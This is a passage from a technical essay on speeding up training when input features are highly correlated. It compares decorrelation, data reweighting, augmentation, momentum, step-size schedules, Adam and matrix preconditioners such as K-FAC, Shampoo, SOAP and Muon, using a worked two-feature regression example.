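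For two features with a correlation of 0.99, M has to stretch the difference direction by a factor of 10. At first the average update increases the stretch by a fraction η_M per step, so the stretch grows exponentially. It reaches 90% of its final value after about 3.0/η_M steps, compared with 4.2/η_M at a correlation of 0.999. Learning to decorrelate the features is therefore much less sensitive to their similarity than learning the weights directly, which takes ten times as long at 0.999 as at 0.99.

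Changing M also changes the network's predictions, which can undo progress on the task. Offergeld and Ahmad prevent this by adjusting the next layer's weights W after every update so that the product WM stays the same. This is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by an estimate of the inverse second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, as some preconditioners do.

They argue that keeping the function unchanged reduces the concern of Wadia and colleagues, because the network can still compute everything it could before. But an invertible whitening of the inputs doesn't limit what a linear model can compute either. Whitening does harm by making the model learn noisy directions as quickly as clean ones, and a decorrelating layer has the same effect. Using a large training set or stopping the updates to M early seems a better protection.

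Decorrelating layers can shorten training on a large dataset. In *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation*, Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, using a similar rule without the correction to W. Each pass took 13% longer, even though they updated the decorrelating matrices from only 10% of the examples in each batch. But the network reached 54.1% accuracy, the best that ordinary training achieved, in 1.5 hours instead of 3.7, and later reached 55.2%. The extra matrices use more memory, especially in wide layers. These accuracies are for ordinary test images, so they do not show whether the network separated similar features better.

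Decorrelating the features may be safer than whitening them, which also equalises their variances. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) compared decorrelation, whitening and batch normalisation on the fixed outputs of four models of internet traffic, each with three datasets. Decorrelation gave the largest improvement in F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) in six of the twelve combinations and never lowered the score. Whitening gave the largest improvement in four and lowered the score in two, while batch normalisation gave the largest in one and lowered the score in two. However, Dalm and colleagues found whitening slightly better than decorrelation on ImageNet.

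### Adding examples where the features vary independently

New examples help in a way that rescaling cannot. Suppose that in a share q of the training data, x1 and x2 are independent, still with mean 0 and variance 1. The average product of the two features is then ρ in the rest of the data and 0 in this share, so the overall correlation is (1−q)ρ and

κ = (1 + (1−q)ρ)/(1 − (1−q)ρ).

The table starts from ρ = 0.99. The step counts are the number of steps needed to reduce the error a hundredfold at step size 1. The last column gives the total number of examples needed to estimate w1 − w2 with a standard error of 0.1 when σ = 1.

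| Share q | Correlation | κ | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 199 | 458 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 99.5 | 229 | 10,050 |
| 2% | 0.970 | 66 | 152 | 6,700 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 17 | 40 | 1,830 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 3 | 7 | 400 |

The smaller eigenvalue is (1−ρ) + qρ, so a share q of about 1−ρ is enough to double it. When q is much larger than 1−ρ but still small, κ is about 2/q and hardly depends on the original similarity.

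The last column shows the advantage over whitening. A whitened linear model converges to the same predictions as an unwhitened one, so it still needs 20,000 examples. An example with independent features gives as much information about the difference as 100 ordinary ones, because the variance along that direction is 1 instead of 0.01. With q = 10%, about 180 new examples and 1,650 ordinary ones estimate the difference as precisely as 20,000 ordinary ones.

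Adding examples chosen so that the features differ works better still. Suppose x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, and every new example has x2 = −x1. If new examples make up 10% of the data, the correlation falls to 0.79 and κ to 8.6. The best share is close to one half, where the correlation reaches zero.

Examples where the features differ may be rare or impossible to collect. Artificial ones help only if they are labelled correctly and contain no new clue to the label. For example, if someone pastes birds onto unusual backgrounds and only those images have visible edges around the bird, the network can learn to treat them as a special case.

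### Giving more weight to the examples already available

If collecting new examples is impossible, training can count the existing exceptions more than once. In the version of the example with features of +1 and −1, x1 and x2 disagree in 0.5% of the data. Counting each disagreement k times gives

κ = 199/k,

so k = 199 makes the two groups equally important and κ equal to 1. This speeds up training but adds no information. The least-squares weights stay exactly the same, because a model with two weights can fit the average target of both groups whatever their importance. With 200 examples there is on average only one disagreement, and at k = 199 half of the loss would depend on its single noisy target.

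Reweighting also requires knowing which examples are the exceptions. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, identify them from the network's behaviour early in training. They train for a few passes, split each class into two clusters by the network's outputs, duplicate every example in the cluster with the higher average loss, and restart training from scratch. The network gives similar outputs to examples that contain a quickly learned feature, which makes the others easy to pick out.

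The method duplicated about 30% of the images on CIFAR-10 and up to 60% on Tiny-ImageNet, so training took 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computation. It lowered the error on ordinary test images for all five datasets in the main comparison, and did considerably better than duplicating random images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Waterbirds it raised performance on the balanced test set by 5.8%. Mislabelled images also have a high loss early in training, so the method may duplicate them too. In the two-feature example, a single duplication at most halves κ, which is far too little at ρ = 0.99.

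### Augmentation and memorised examples

A large network may never learn a rare feature, because it can memorise the few examples that need it first. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) analyses this in a model of a two-layer convolutional network, where each image contains one of several useful features and a patch of random noise. The time to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its frequency. The time to memorise one image by its noise is proportional to the number of images, and shorter if the noise is larger.

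The network learns the rare feature only if enough training images contain it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number needed is the ratio of the noise's length to the feature's, raised to a power of at least three. If the noise is five times as long as the feature, that means at least 125 images. With fewer, the network still classifies every training image correctly, but it gets about half of the new images with the rare feature wrong, as it would by guessing. Longer training might still help, but the gradients are small by then.

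Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, can change which features a network learns. Adding a horizontally flipped copy of each cow picture, for example, makes left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones. Shen and colleagues proved that if augmentation makes all the features equally frequent, the network learns them all before it memorises the noise. In their equations, exact duplicates don't have this effect, because they speed up learning the feature and memorising the noise equally. Altered copies avoid this problem because they combine the same feature with different noise.

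Augmentation can also make the wrong feature harder to learn. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to CIFAR-10 images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. When they randomly shifted the row vertically by up to two pixels in each pass, accuracy on test images without the row improved significantly. The row still predicted the label just as reliably, and no other pixels had changed. A small change to a feature can therefore slow its learning without altering any correlation with the label.

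Collecting more data of the usual kind may not help. Another experiment started with a balanced dataset, in which the useful feature appeared equally often at each of 15 positions, then added examples with the feature at only one position. Test accuracy on balanced data stayed the same or fell unless the noise was very large.

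## Momentum, step sizes and per-weight scaling

Changing the rule that turns gradients into steps can also speed up gradient descent, without any change to the data. None of the rules below uses the correlation between x1 and x2, but momentum and varying step sizes still save most of the steps. Adam gives every weight its own step size, and people train most large language models with it, but it helps much less with similar features than you might expect from its popularity.

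### Momentum

Polyak's heavy-ball method, from 1964, adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one:

new weights = weights − η × gradient + β × (weights − previous weights)

Successive gradients point the same way along the flat floor of the valley, so momentum makes the steps there grow. Gradients across the valley alternate in direction and partly cancel.

To see how much this saves, take a direction with eigenvalue λ. The error e after t steps obeys

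e(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)·e(t) − β·e(t−1).

The solutions are combinations of powers zᵗ, where z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0. The two roots of this equation multiply to β. If they are complex, they have the same size, which must be √β, so the error shrinks by a factor of √β per step whatever λ is. The roots are complex when ηλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)². One choice of η and β can therefore serve every direction at once, provided that κ is no larger than the ratio of these two limits. Setting the ratio equal to κ gives

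√β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1),

the rate that Liu and Ye (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, quote for heavy ball on quadratic losses. Ordinary gradient descent has κ in place of √κ, so the number of steps falls from order κ to order √κ.

At ρ = 0.99, √κ is 14.1 and the best settings are η = 1.75 and β = 0.75. Each step eventually multiplies the error by about 0.868, and at that rate a hundredfold reduction takes about 33 steps instead of 458. A run that starts from zero weights does worse at first. The first step overshoots and makes the error in the common direction 2.5 times as large, and after six steps that error is five times its starting size. Including this early growth, the weights take 64 steps to get a hundred times closer to (1, 0).

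Nesterov's version of momentum computes the gradient at the point where momentum alone would carry the weights. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) gives both this version and Polyak's. Nesterov's is steadier on this problem. With η = 1/(1+ρ), the first step removes all the error in the common direction, and the error in the difference direction falls a hundredfold in 90 steps.

The exact value of β is not critical. With the default of 0.9, all directions can shrink at the same rate if κ is below about 1,440. A hundredfold reduction then takes about 87 steps at the settled rate, whether ρ is 0.9 or 0.99.

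### The limit for methods that use only gradients

Order √κ steps is the best possible in general. Nemirovsky and Yudin proved in 1979 that any deterministic method that uses only the loss's values and gradients needs at least order √κ steps on some losses. Liu and Ye describe a simpler argument by Nesterov for methods that move only along the gradients they have computed. It uses a quadratic loss that links each weight to the next in a chain. A method that starts with every weight at zero can make at most one more weight non-zero with each gradient, and the minimum has non-zero weights further along the chain than the method has reached.

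The argument needs more variables than steps, so it does not apply to two features. Conjugate gradients, a method from 1952, solves the noiseless two-feature regression in two steps. After t steps of any such method, the error in a direction is its starting value multiplied by a polynomial in λ, of degree at most t and equal to 1 at λ = 0. With only two eigenvalues, the polynomial

(1 − λ/1.99)(1 − λ/0.01)

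is zero at both, so degree 2 is enough. Conjugate gradients finds the right polynomial from the gradients, without knowing the eigenvalues. Its first step goes from zero to (0.5025, 0.4975), almost the average of the two features, and its second goes to (1, 0). With thousands of features and a spread of eigenvalues it loses most of this advantage, and it relies on exact gradients of a quadratic loss.

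### Varying the step size

The same polynomial shows that plain gradient descent could also finish in two steps, with step sizes 1/1.99 and 1/0.01 = 100. A step of 100 is far above the stability limit of 1.005, but that limit applies only when the same step size is repeated. Gradient descent can still converge with a single long step if other steps cancel the overshoot.

Someone who knows only the range of the eigenvalues can use Chebyshev steps, which Young proposed in 1953. For n steps on eigenvalues between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, the step sizes are

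η_k = 1/(1 + ρ·cos((2k − 1)π/2n)), for k = 1, …, n.

These step sizes make the largest remaining error over the whole range as small as any n step sizes chosen in advance can. At ρ = 0.99, 38 steps with sizes from 0.5 to 92 reduce the error a hundredfold. The order of the steps does not matter in exact arithmetic, but on a computer a bad order can enormously amplify rounding errors.

Chebyshev steps work because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. On other losses, a long step can land where the curvature differs, so the short steps no longer cancel the overshoot. For decades nobody knew whether varying the step size could change the order of the step count on such losses.

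The silver schedule does. Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II*, give a formula for convex losses. Let s = 1 + √2, the silver ratio, and let v be the number of times that 2 divides i. The i-th step size is then

1 + s^(v−1),

divided by the largest curvature of the loss. The first eight values are 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41 and 6.83, so ever longer steps appear at ever longer intervals. *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I* (2023) has a version for strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below a positive minimum. It needs order κ^0.786 steps, where κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For κ = 199, κ^0.786 is 64 and √κ is 14.

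Altschuler and Parrilo conjectured that no schedule chosen in advance could do better. In September 2026, Liu and Ye proved this for non-negative steps, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of κ. Two months later, *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) removed that factor and allowed negative steps. So on general strongly convex losses, no fixed schedule can match momentum. Liu and Ye note that exact line search, which chooses each step to minimise the loss along the gradient, also still takes order κ steps in the worst case.

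In the two-feature regression, running the first 127 silver steps twice brings the weights more than a hundred times closer to (1, 0). This takes 254 steps, compared with 38 for Chebyshev, so the silver schedule is a poor choice when the loss is known to be quadratic.

### Why noisy gradients limit both remedies

All these counts assume exact gradients. If each gradient instead comes from a batch of m examples whose targets contain noise of variance σ², it has a random error of variance λσ²/m along a direction with eigenvalue λ. Each step multiplies this error by the step size. With m = 100 and σ = 1, the longest of the 38 Chebyshev steps would add an error of about 0.9 to the weight in the difference direction and 13 in the common direction. The correct weight in each direction is 0.71. Momentum has a milder form of this problem because it carries each gradient's random error into later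 steps, where the error's total effect grows to 1/(1 − β) times its initial effect.

In *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, Everett and Paquette (2026) analysed least squares with noisy targets and inputs that are often zero, like the inputs for rare words in a language model. With a constant learning rate, the error stops falling at a floor set mainly by that rate. When they chose learning rates that gave momentum and ordinary SGD the same floor, momentum was at most about twice as fast, and only for β in a narrow range. Too much momentum made training far slower.

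That comparison applies when all inputs are equally frequent. When common and rare words share one learning rate, the ratio of their frequencies acts as a condition number, and momentum helps more at large batch sizes. It raises the batch size beyond which larger batches stop helping by a factor of about the square root of that ratio. Roughly the same should hold for the version of the regression with ±1 features, where x1 and x2 disagree in one example out of 200.

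If the targets contain no noise, the remaining randomness comes from which examples are in the batch. For this case Garg and Dereziński (2026), in *Perfect Parallelization in Mini-Batch SGD with Classical Momentum Acceleration*, proved that SGD with momentum needs order

κ/m + √κ

steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here κ depends on the largest single example as well as on the average, and is 200 for the ±1 features at ρ = 0.99. With one example per batch, momentum gains nothing. Each doubling of the batch then halves the number of steps, until m is around √κ, or about 14 (the theory leaves the constant open). At that size, a disagreement between x1 and x2 turns up about once every 14 steps. The total number of examples stays of order κ throughout, so momentum saves time on parallel hardware but not data. Without momentum, larger batches hardly reduce the number of steps at all.

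Their theory suggests a simple rule, β = 1 − 1/m, up to the point where the gain levels off. They tested it on four regression datasets with a related method that updates blocks of weights. The rule gave close to the best β for moderate batches, and the total work stayed constant as the batches grew, as predicted. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) illustrates the same pattern with a toy problem, in which momentum is necessary for a few long steps with little noise but not for many short, noisy ones.

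Momentum can also improve the accuracy reached with a given number of examples, but only on hard problems. In *The Optimality of (Accelerated) SGD for High-Dimensional Quadratic Optimization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that momentum helps the model learn the target faster but does not improve the order of the error from noise. They prove that with many features whose variances fall off as a power law, momentum can improve the overall rate when the correct weights are larger in lower-variance directions. The correct weights follow this pattern when the target depends on small differences between features.

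### Why Adam gives similar features the same scale

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. Each step changes the weight by

−α·m/√v,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A weight whose gradients are usually large therefore gets a smaller multiple of them. Adagrad, an older method, divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Both are diagonal preconditioners: they multiply the gradient by a matrix that is zero off the diagonal.

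Per-weight scaling corrects for differences in the features' units. If x1 is recorded in units that give it a standard deviation of 100, while x2 still has a standard deviation of 1, κ rises from 199 to about 500,000. Dividing each gradient by the variance of its feature brings κ back to 199.

With standardised features, the gradient is (−1, −0.99) at zero weights and (−0.005, 0.005) at (½, ½). The two squared gradients are nearly equal at the first point and exactly equal at the second, so Adam gives both weights practically the same scale and acts like gradient descent with the single step size α/√v. This step size grows as the gradients shrink, which can speed up progress along the valley floor until the step size passes the stability limit. The weights then start to oscillate along the common direction, and the larger gradients raise v, which shrinks the step size again. Adam can thus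 find a good step size without tuning, but without momentum that step size still removes only about 1% of the error in the difference direction per step.

No other pair of scales would help. For any 2 × 2 covariance matrix, κ + 2 + 1/κ equals the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by their product. If scaling gives the two features variances a and b, this is

(a + b)²/(ab(1 − ρ²)),

which is smallest when a = b. With more features, equal variances may not be the best choice, but they come close. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, cites van der Sluis's 1969 theorem that they give a κ within a factor m of the lowest any diagonal scaling can reach, where m is the largest number of non-zero entries in a row. (For some matrices, as *Optimal Preconditioning is a Geodesically Convex Optimization Problem* (2025) shows, this kind of scaling even raises κ.)

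The same method works well after recoding the inputs as their sum and difference, because only the unequal variances then need correcting. Das, Agarwal and colleagues proved a general form of this for Adam without momentum in *Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (2024). For uncorrelated inputs, the number of steps depends on the smaller of κ and the number of weights (2 here). For correlated inputs with equal variances, their bound on the number of steps is of order κ, as for gradient descent. They also found that Adam can be slower than gradient descent when the correlations are strong.

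Noise weakens the benefit of recoding because Adam scales by the size of the gradients, not by the variances. When noise in the targets dominates, the typical gradient along a direction is proportional to √λ instead of λ, so dividing by it leaves κ at √199, or about 14.

### What happens when the parameters rotate

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand whether the slow directions line up with individual weights. One way to find out is to randomly rotate the space of all the weights and train again. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, follows the same path in rotated form, so any change in Adam's speed comes from its dependence on the original coordinates.

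In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated each gradient, let Adam compute a step, and rotated the step back. Training slowed by 16% for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but hardly changed for a ResNet-50. Rotation also made the scales that Adam assigned to different weights more alike, as they are for two standardised features. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also found that rotation made Adam significantly worse on GPT-2.

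The ordinary coordinates are therefore better than random ones, but not the best. Maes and colleagues rotated each layer of GPT-2 onto the main directions of its gradient matrix, recomputing them every 200 steps, and the model trained faster than it did without rotation. Rotating a network's layers this way corresponds to recoding two features as a sum and a difference.

Podorozhny directly measured how much Adam's scaling reduces κ. In six networks trained to reproduce images or three-dimensional shapes, κ fell by factors of 16 to 887. On a test function whose steep and flat directions mix many coordinates, it fell only from 2.0 million to 1.5 million. A low κ did not guarantee success, since Adam stopped at a saddle in one image network even though κ was 61 after scaling.

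Rotation can also change which solution Adam finds. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started two copies of a transformer that computed the same function but had rotated internal coordinates in their attention layers. Under gradient descent the copies stayed together, apart from rounding errors. Under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. In a simpler classification problem, *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that even a small rotation of the data can leave Adam with a worse decision boundary than gradient descent. A model trained with Adam may therefore divide its weight between two similar features differently depending on how they were encoded.

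### Choosing a method

The weights start at zero, and the table gives the number of steps needed to reduce their distance from (1, 0) to a hundredth of its starting value, with exact gradients and the best settings. The silver counts are for whole rounds of 31, 127 and 511 steps.

| Method | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999 | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step size | 44 | 458 | 4,603 | Training loss is low and flat, but the two weights are still drifting apart |
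| Heavy-ball momentum | 17 | 64 | 232 | Loss swings up and down, or levels off at a floor that drops when η is reduced |
| Chebyshev steps | 12 | 38 | 119 | Loss jumps at the long steps and does not come back down |
| Silver steps | 31 | 254 | 1,533 | Loss is still high at the end of a round, often because the largest curvature was underestimated |
| Conjugate gradients | 2 | 2 | 2 | Progress stalls or reverses when the batch changes between steps |
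| Diagonal scaling, standardised features | 44 | 458 | 4,603 | The two weights have nearly equal v and separate slowly |
| Diagonal scaling after recoding | 1 | 1 | 1 | The weight on the difference jumps about because it fits noise |

For a linear model small enough to use exact gradients, conjugate gradients is the obvious choice. For a network, momentum is the first thing to try, with batches large enough for it to help. At ρ = 0.9 these methods eliminate few steps, and a constant step size is often enough. At ρ = 0.999 momentum eliminates more than 4,000 steps. No method in the table reduces the number of examples needed when the targets are noisy.

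If Adam is slow to separate two features, comparing v for their weights helps explain why. If the values are very different, Adam is already correcting a difference in scale. If the values are nearly equal and the features are highly correlated, no per-weight step size will separate the features faster, and the step rule has to account for the correlation.

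## Preconditioners that use the correlations between inputs

To account for the correlation between x1 and x2, a step rule can multiply the gradient by the inverse of their covariance matrix:

new weights = old weights − η × (Σ + μI)⁻¹ × gradient

Here the damping μ is zero or a small positive number. When μ = 0, preconditioning turns the gradient Σe into Σ⁻¹Σe = e, the error in the weights, so one step with η = 1 reaches (1, 0) from any starting point. At (½, ½), for example, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the gradient (−0.005, 0.005) into (−½, ½). In a linear model, this has the same effect as whitening the inputs, except that the weights still apply to the original features.

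With damping, a step of size 1 removes a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ. If μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, the step removes 99.5% of the error in the common direction and 50% in the difference direction. The condition number κ is now the ratio of these two fractions, so it falls from 199 to 1.99. At the best step size, the error then shrinks a hundredfold in five steps instead of 458. The same damping slows learning more when the inputs are more similar. For small μ, κ is about 1 + μ/(1−ρ), so μ = 0.01 leaves κ at about 11 when ρ = 0.999.

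### What damping trades away

Damping gives up some speed in the difference direction in exchange for less noise. Recall that target noise gives the gradient from a batch of m examples a random error of variance λσ²/m. The preconditioner divides that error by λ + μ, so a step of size 1 adds an error of variance

λσ²/(m(λ + μ)²)

to the weight. Without damping this is σ²/(mλ), which grows without limit as the features become more alike. With damping it is never more than σ²/(4mμ), the value at λ = μ. The table uses ρ = 0.99, σ = 1 and batches of 100. For comparison, the correct weight along the difference direction is 0.71.

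| Damping μ | κ | Steps at the best step size | Noise (standard deviation) that a step of size 1 adds to the difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 25 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 67 | 155 | 0.01 |
| No preconditioner | 199 | 458 | 0.01 |

The step counts are for exact gradients. When the gradients are noisy, a single undamped step can leave an error larger than the correct weight, so the step size has to shrink later in training.

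With damping μ, one step of size 1 from zero weights lands exactly on the ridge regression solution with penalty μ. Without noise, that solution is (0.7475, 0.2475) for μ = 0.01. With 200 noisy examples, 0.01 happens to be the best ridge penalty, so stopping after that one step would be best. Each further step halves the remaining distance to the least-squares weight along the difference direction and fits more of the noise.

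### Four methods for a layer of weights

A full preconditioner has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large for a neural network. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full preconditioner would have about 280 trillion entries. For such a layer, the methods below use matrices no larger than 4,096 × 4,096, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. W is the layer's weight matrix, with one row per output and one column per input, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. On a single example, G = δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs.

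**K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) comes from Martens and Grosse, who introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). It averages xxᵀ over examples to get a matrix A, averages δδᵀ to get a matrix B, adds damping to both, and replaces G with

B⁻¹GA⁻¹.

The K-FAC update would be the exact natural gradient for the layer if x and δ were independent. In the two-feature regression, B is a single number and A is Σ, so K-FAC is the full preconditioner.

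In deeper networks the approximation is less accurate, and Martens and Grosse found that simple damping had to stay large to compensate. They note that large damping overwhelms the small eigenvalues, which correspond to the difference between two similar features. They therefore computed a damped step and then rescaled it using the exact Fisher matrix. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016), a later paper on K-FAC, describes how the method adjusts its damping. K-FAC compares the actual fall in the loss after each step with the fall that the quadratic model predicted, and reduces the damping when the prediction was accurate.

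**Shampoo** needs only the gradients. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, proved that it converges on convex losses. It accumulates GGᵀ in a matrix L and GᵀG in a matrix R, and replaces G with

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

Some later versions use the power −1/2 on each side. Computing these roots takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the layer's width, so the version that won AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms, recomputed them only every 100 steps. It also used grafting, which rescales each layer's step to the length that Adam's step would have had.

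In *Purifying Shampoo* (2025), Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues investigated why Shampoo needs grafting. Shampoo without grafting, with roots recomputed every 100 steps, did worse than AdamW (Adam with weight decay) on a small image dataset at every setting they tried. They traced the problem to eigenvalues that were out of date and badly scaled. When they corrected the eigenvalues at every step, while still updating the eigenvectors every 100 steps, Shampoo matched or beat the grafted version on two image networks.

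**SOAP** makes this correction by running Adam in rotated coordinates. It finds the eigenvectors of L and R, rotates the gradient onto them, scales each rotated entry with Adam, and rotates the result back. It therefore automatically recodes similar features as a sum and a difference. Vyas and colleagues (2024) showed in *SOAP* that Shampoo with the power 1/2 is equivalent to running Adafactor, a memory-saving approximation of Adam, in the same coordinates. SOAP has only one more setting than Adam, the number of steps between updates of the eigenvectors.

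To save computation, SOAP usually works on blocks of a weight matrix. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) uses blocks of at most 512 coordinates and doesn't precondition any side longer than 10,000, such as a language model's vocabulary. If two similar features fall into different blocks, the preconditioner has no entry for their correlation, so it cannot correct for it.

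**Muon**, from Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, stores no preconditioner. It takes the gradient with momentum, M, whose singular value decomposition is M = USVᵀ, and replaces it with UVᵀ. This keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1. Shampoo would take the same step if it used only the current gradient in L and R. To avoid an exact decomposition, Muon scales M to length 1 and repeats the Newton–Schulz update five times:

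X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.

The table compares the methods' resource requirements for a square matrix of N weights. The last column gives κ for a single linear output at ρ = 0.99, assuming no damping and gradients dominated by noise in the targets. Under these conditions, GᵀG is on average proportional to Σ, so Shampoo and SOAP correct only part of the imbalance.

| Method | Numbers stored | Main extra computation | κ left |
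|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2N | A few operations per weight | 199 |
| K-FAC | 4N | Two matrix inverses, updated periodically | 1 |
| Shampoo, grafted from Adam | 6N | Two inverse roots, updated periodically | 53 (power 1/4) or 14 (power 1/2) |
| SOAP | 6N | Two sets of eigenvectors, updated periodically, and four matrix products per step | 14 |
| Muon | N | About 15 matrix products per step | 199 |

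Despite the matrix products, Jordan and colleagues report that Muon makes each training step less than 3% longer. *Gram Newton-Schulz* rearranges the calculation to work on the smaller matrix XXᵀ, which cuts the optimizer's share of training time by up to half in models with a trillion weights.

### When removing the singular values helps

With a single linear output, Muon does no better than gradient descent because G has only one row. The only non-zero singular value of G is its length, so UVᵀ is G/|G|, and Muon changes only the length of the gradient descent step, not its direction. With a constant step size, the weights soon bounce from side to side along the common direction, and each step removes about 1% of the error in the difference direction, as in gradient descent. K-FAC avoids this because it computes Σ from the inputs instead of from the current gradient.

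If the model has two outputs and must reproduce both x1 and x2, the correct W is the identity matrix. At W = 0 the gradient is −Σ, whose singular values are 1.99 and 0.01 when ρ = 0.99. Setting both to 1 turns the gradient into −I, so every step adds η to both diagonal weights. With η = 0.01 the model reaches the correct weights after 100 steps, however similar the inputs are. Gradient descent needs 458 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold at ρ = 0.99 and 4,603 at ρ = 0.999. Five Newton–Schulz rounds are accurate enough, since they turn the two singular values into about 0.70 and 1.15 instead of exactly 1.

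The outputs have to depend on the features in different ways. If both targets were x1, the two rows of G would be identical, the rank would be one, and Muon would again not help. The batch also has to contain varied examples, because the gradient from a single example always has rank one, however many outputs there are (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*).

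Noise is another limit. With batches of 100 and σ = 1, the random part of the gradient along the difference direction is as large as the signal at the start of training. Muon amplifies both equally, so it relies on momentum to average out the noise.

### Learning features from inputs with unequal variances

In a network with a hidden layer, correlated inputs can affect which features the network learns as well as how fast it learns them. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) studies this in two models.

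The first is a two-layer linear network with many inputs and several outputs. The outputs depend on only k combinations of the inputs, which the first layer has to learn. Zhang and colleagues measure the first layer's error as a distance that ranges from 0 (the correct combinations) to 1 (at least one learned combination is at right angles to all the correct ones). In the two-feature regression, where the correct combination is x1 alone, weights of (½, ½) are at a distance of 0.71.

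If relevant inputs are correlated with irrelevant ones, SGD keeps adding irrelevant inputs to the hidden features, just as the first step of the regression gives x2 almost as much weight as x1. SGD also learns slowly when the outputs depend strongly on one combination of inputs and weakly on another. It is slow to learn the weak one even if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the data is unlimited. Let q be the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of F*ᵀF*, where F* is the correct second layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any step size fixed in advance, there are problems on which each step multiplies the distance by at least 1 − 4q. With q = 1/199, reducing the distance a hundredfold on such a problem takes at least 227 steps.

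A simplified version of K-FAC removes both problems. It multiplies the first layer's gradient by the inverse covariance of the inputs on one side and by the inverse of FᵀF on the other, where F is the current second layer. Apart from noise, each step then multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 0.9η, regardless of the condition numbers.

But this theorem applies only if training uses fresh data for each update and starts at a distance of at most 0.01 divided by both the condition number of the input covariance and that of F*. If the input covariance has a condition number of 199, the starting distance can be at most 0.00005, so for very similar features the theorem covers only the last stretch of training. Its noise term also contains 1 divided by the smallest input variance, so the number of examples needed still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ).

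The experiments started from less favourable weights. With 100 inputs, 15 outputs, 8 hidden features and batches of 1,024, several methods lowered the training loss but hardly reduced the distance to the correct features. K-FAC reduced the distance most and also gave the lowest error on a new task that shared the same features, with only the output layer retrained. Adam helped only a little. The exact natural gradient did much worse than K-FAC, which suggests that K-FAC's advantage does not come from closely approximating the natural gradient.

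Batch normalisation lowered the training loss but did not recover the right features. The model learns features in rescaled coordinates, and new data with a different covariance are rescaled differently, so the learned features no longer fit. In a linear model, applying the training set's rescaling to new data would avoid this.

In the second model, the target is a nonlinear function of the input along one direction β, plus noise. Zhang and colleagues analyse a single large step on the first layer of a two-layer network, in the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples grow in proportion. They assume that β is random with no preferred direction and that the target has a linear part. They prove that SGD then adds a multiple of the average of input times target to every hidden unit's weights. With many examples, this average points along Σβ rather than β. K-FAC adds a multiple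 of the ridge regression estimate, which points along β if there are enough examples and little damping.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 inputs and 6,000 examples, giving half of the inputs a variance of 1 + ε and the other half 1 − ε. These variances match the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for 100 pairs of features with a correlation of ε within each pair. As ε rose, SGD's direction moved away from β, while K-FAC's remained accurate. With unlimited examples, the cosine between SGD's direction and β is 1/√(1 + ε²). At ε = 0.99 the cosine is 0.71, which is an angle of about 45 degrees, the same as the angle between (½, ½) and (1, 0).

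When the features are very similar, undamped K-FAC cannot do this well with only 6,000 examples. The quadratic part of the target and the label noise both add noise to its estimate, and dividing by a variance of 0.01 greatly amplifies that noise. I calculate from the theory that the cosine at ε = 0.99 would be about 0.47 for undamped K-FAC, 0.69 for SGD and 0.74 for K-FAC with the best damping. Undamped K-FAC is better than SGD only up to an ε of about 0.97.

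### Spectral gradient descent on squared measurements

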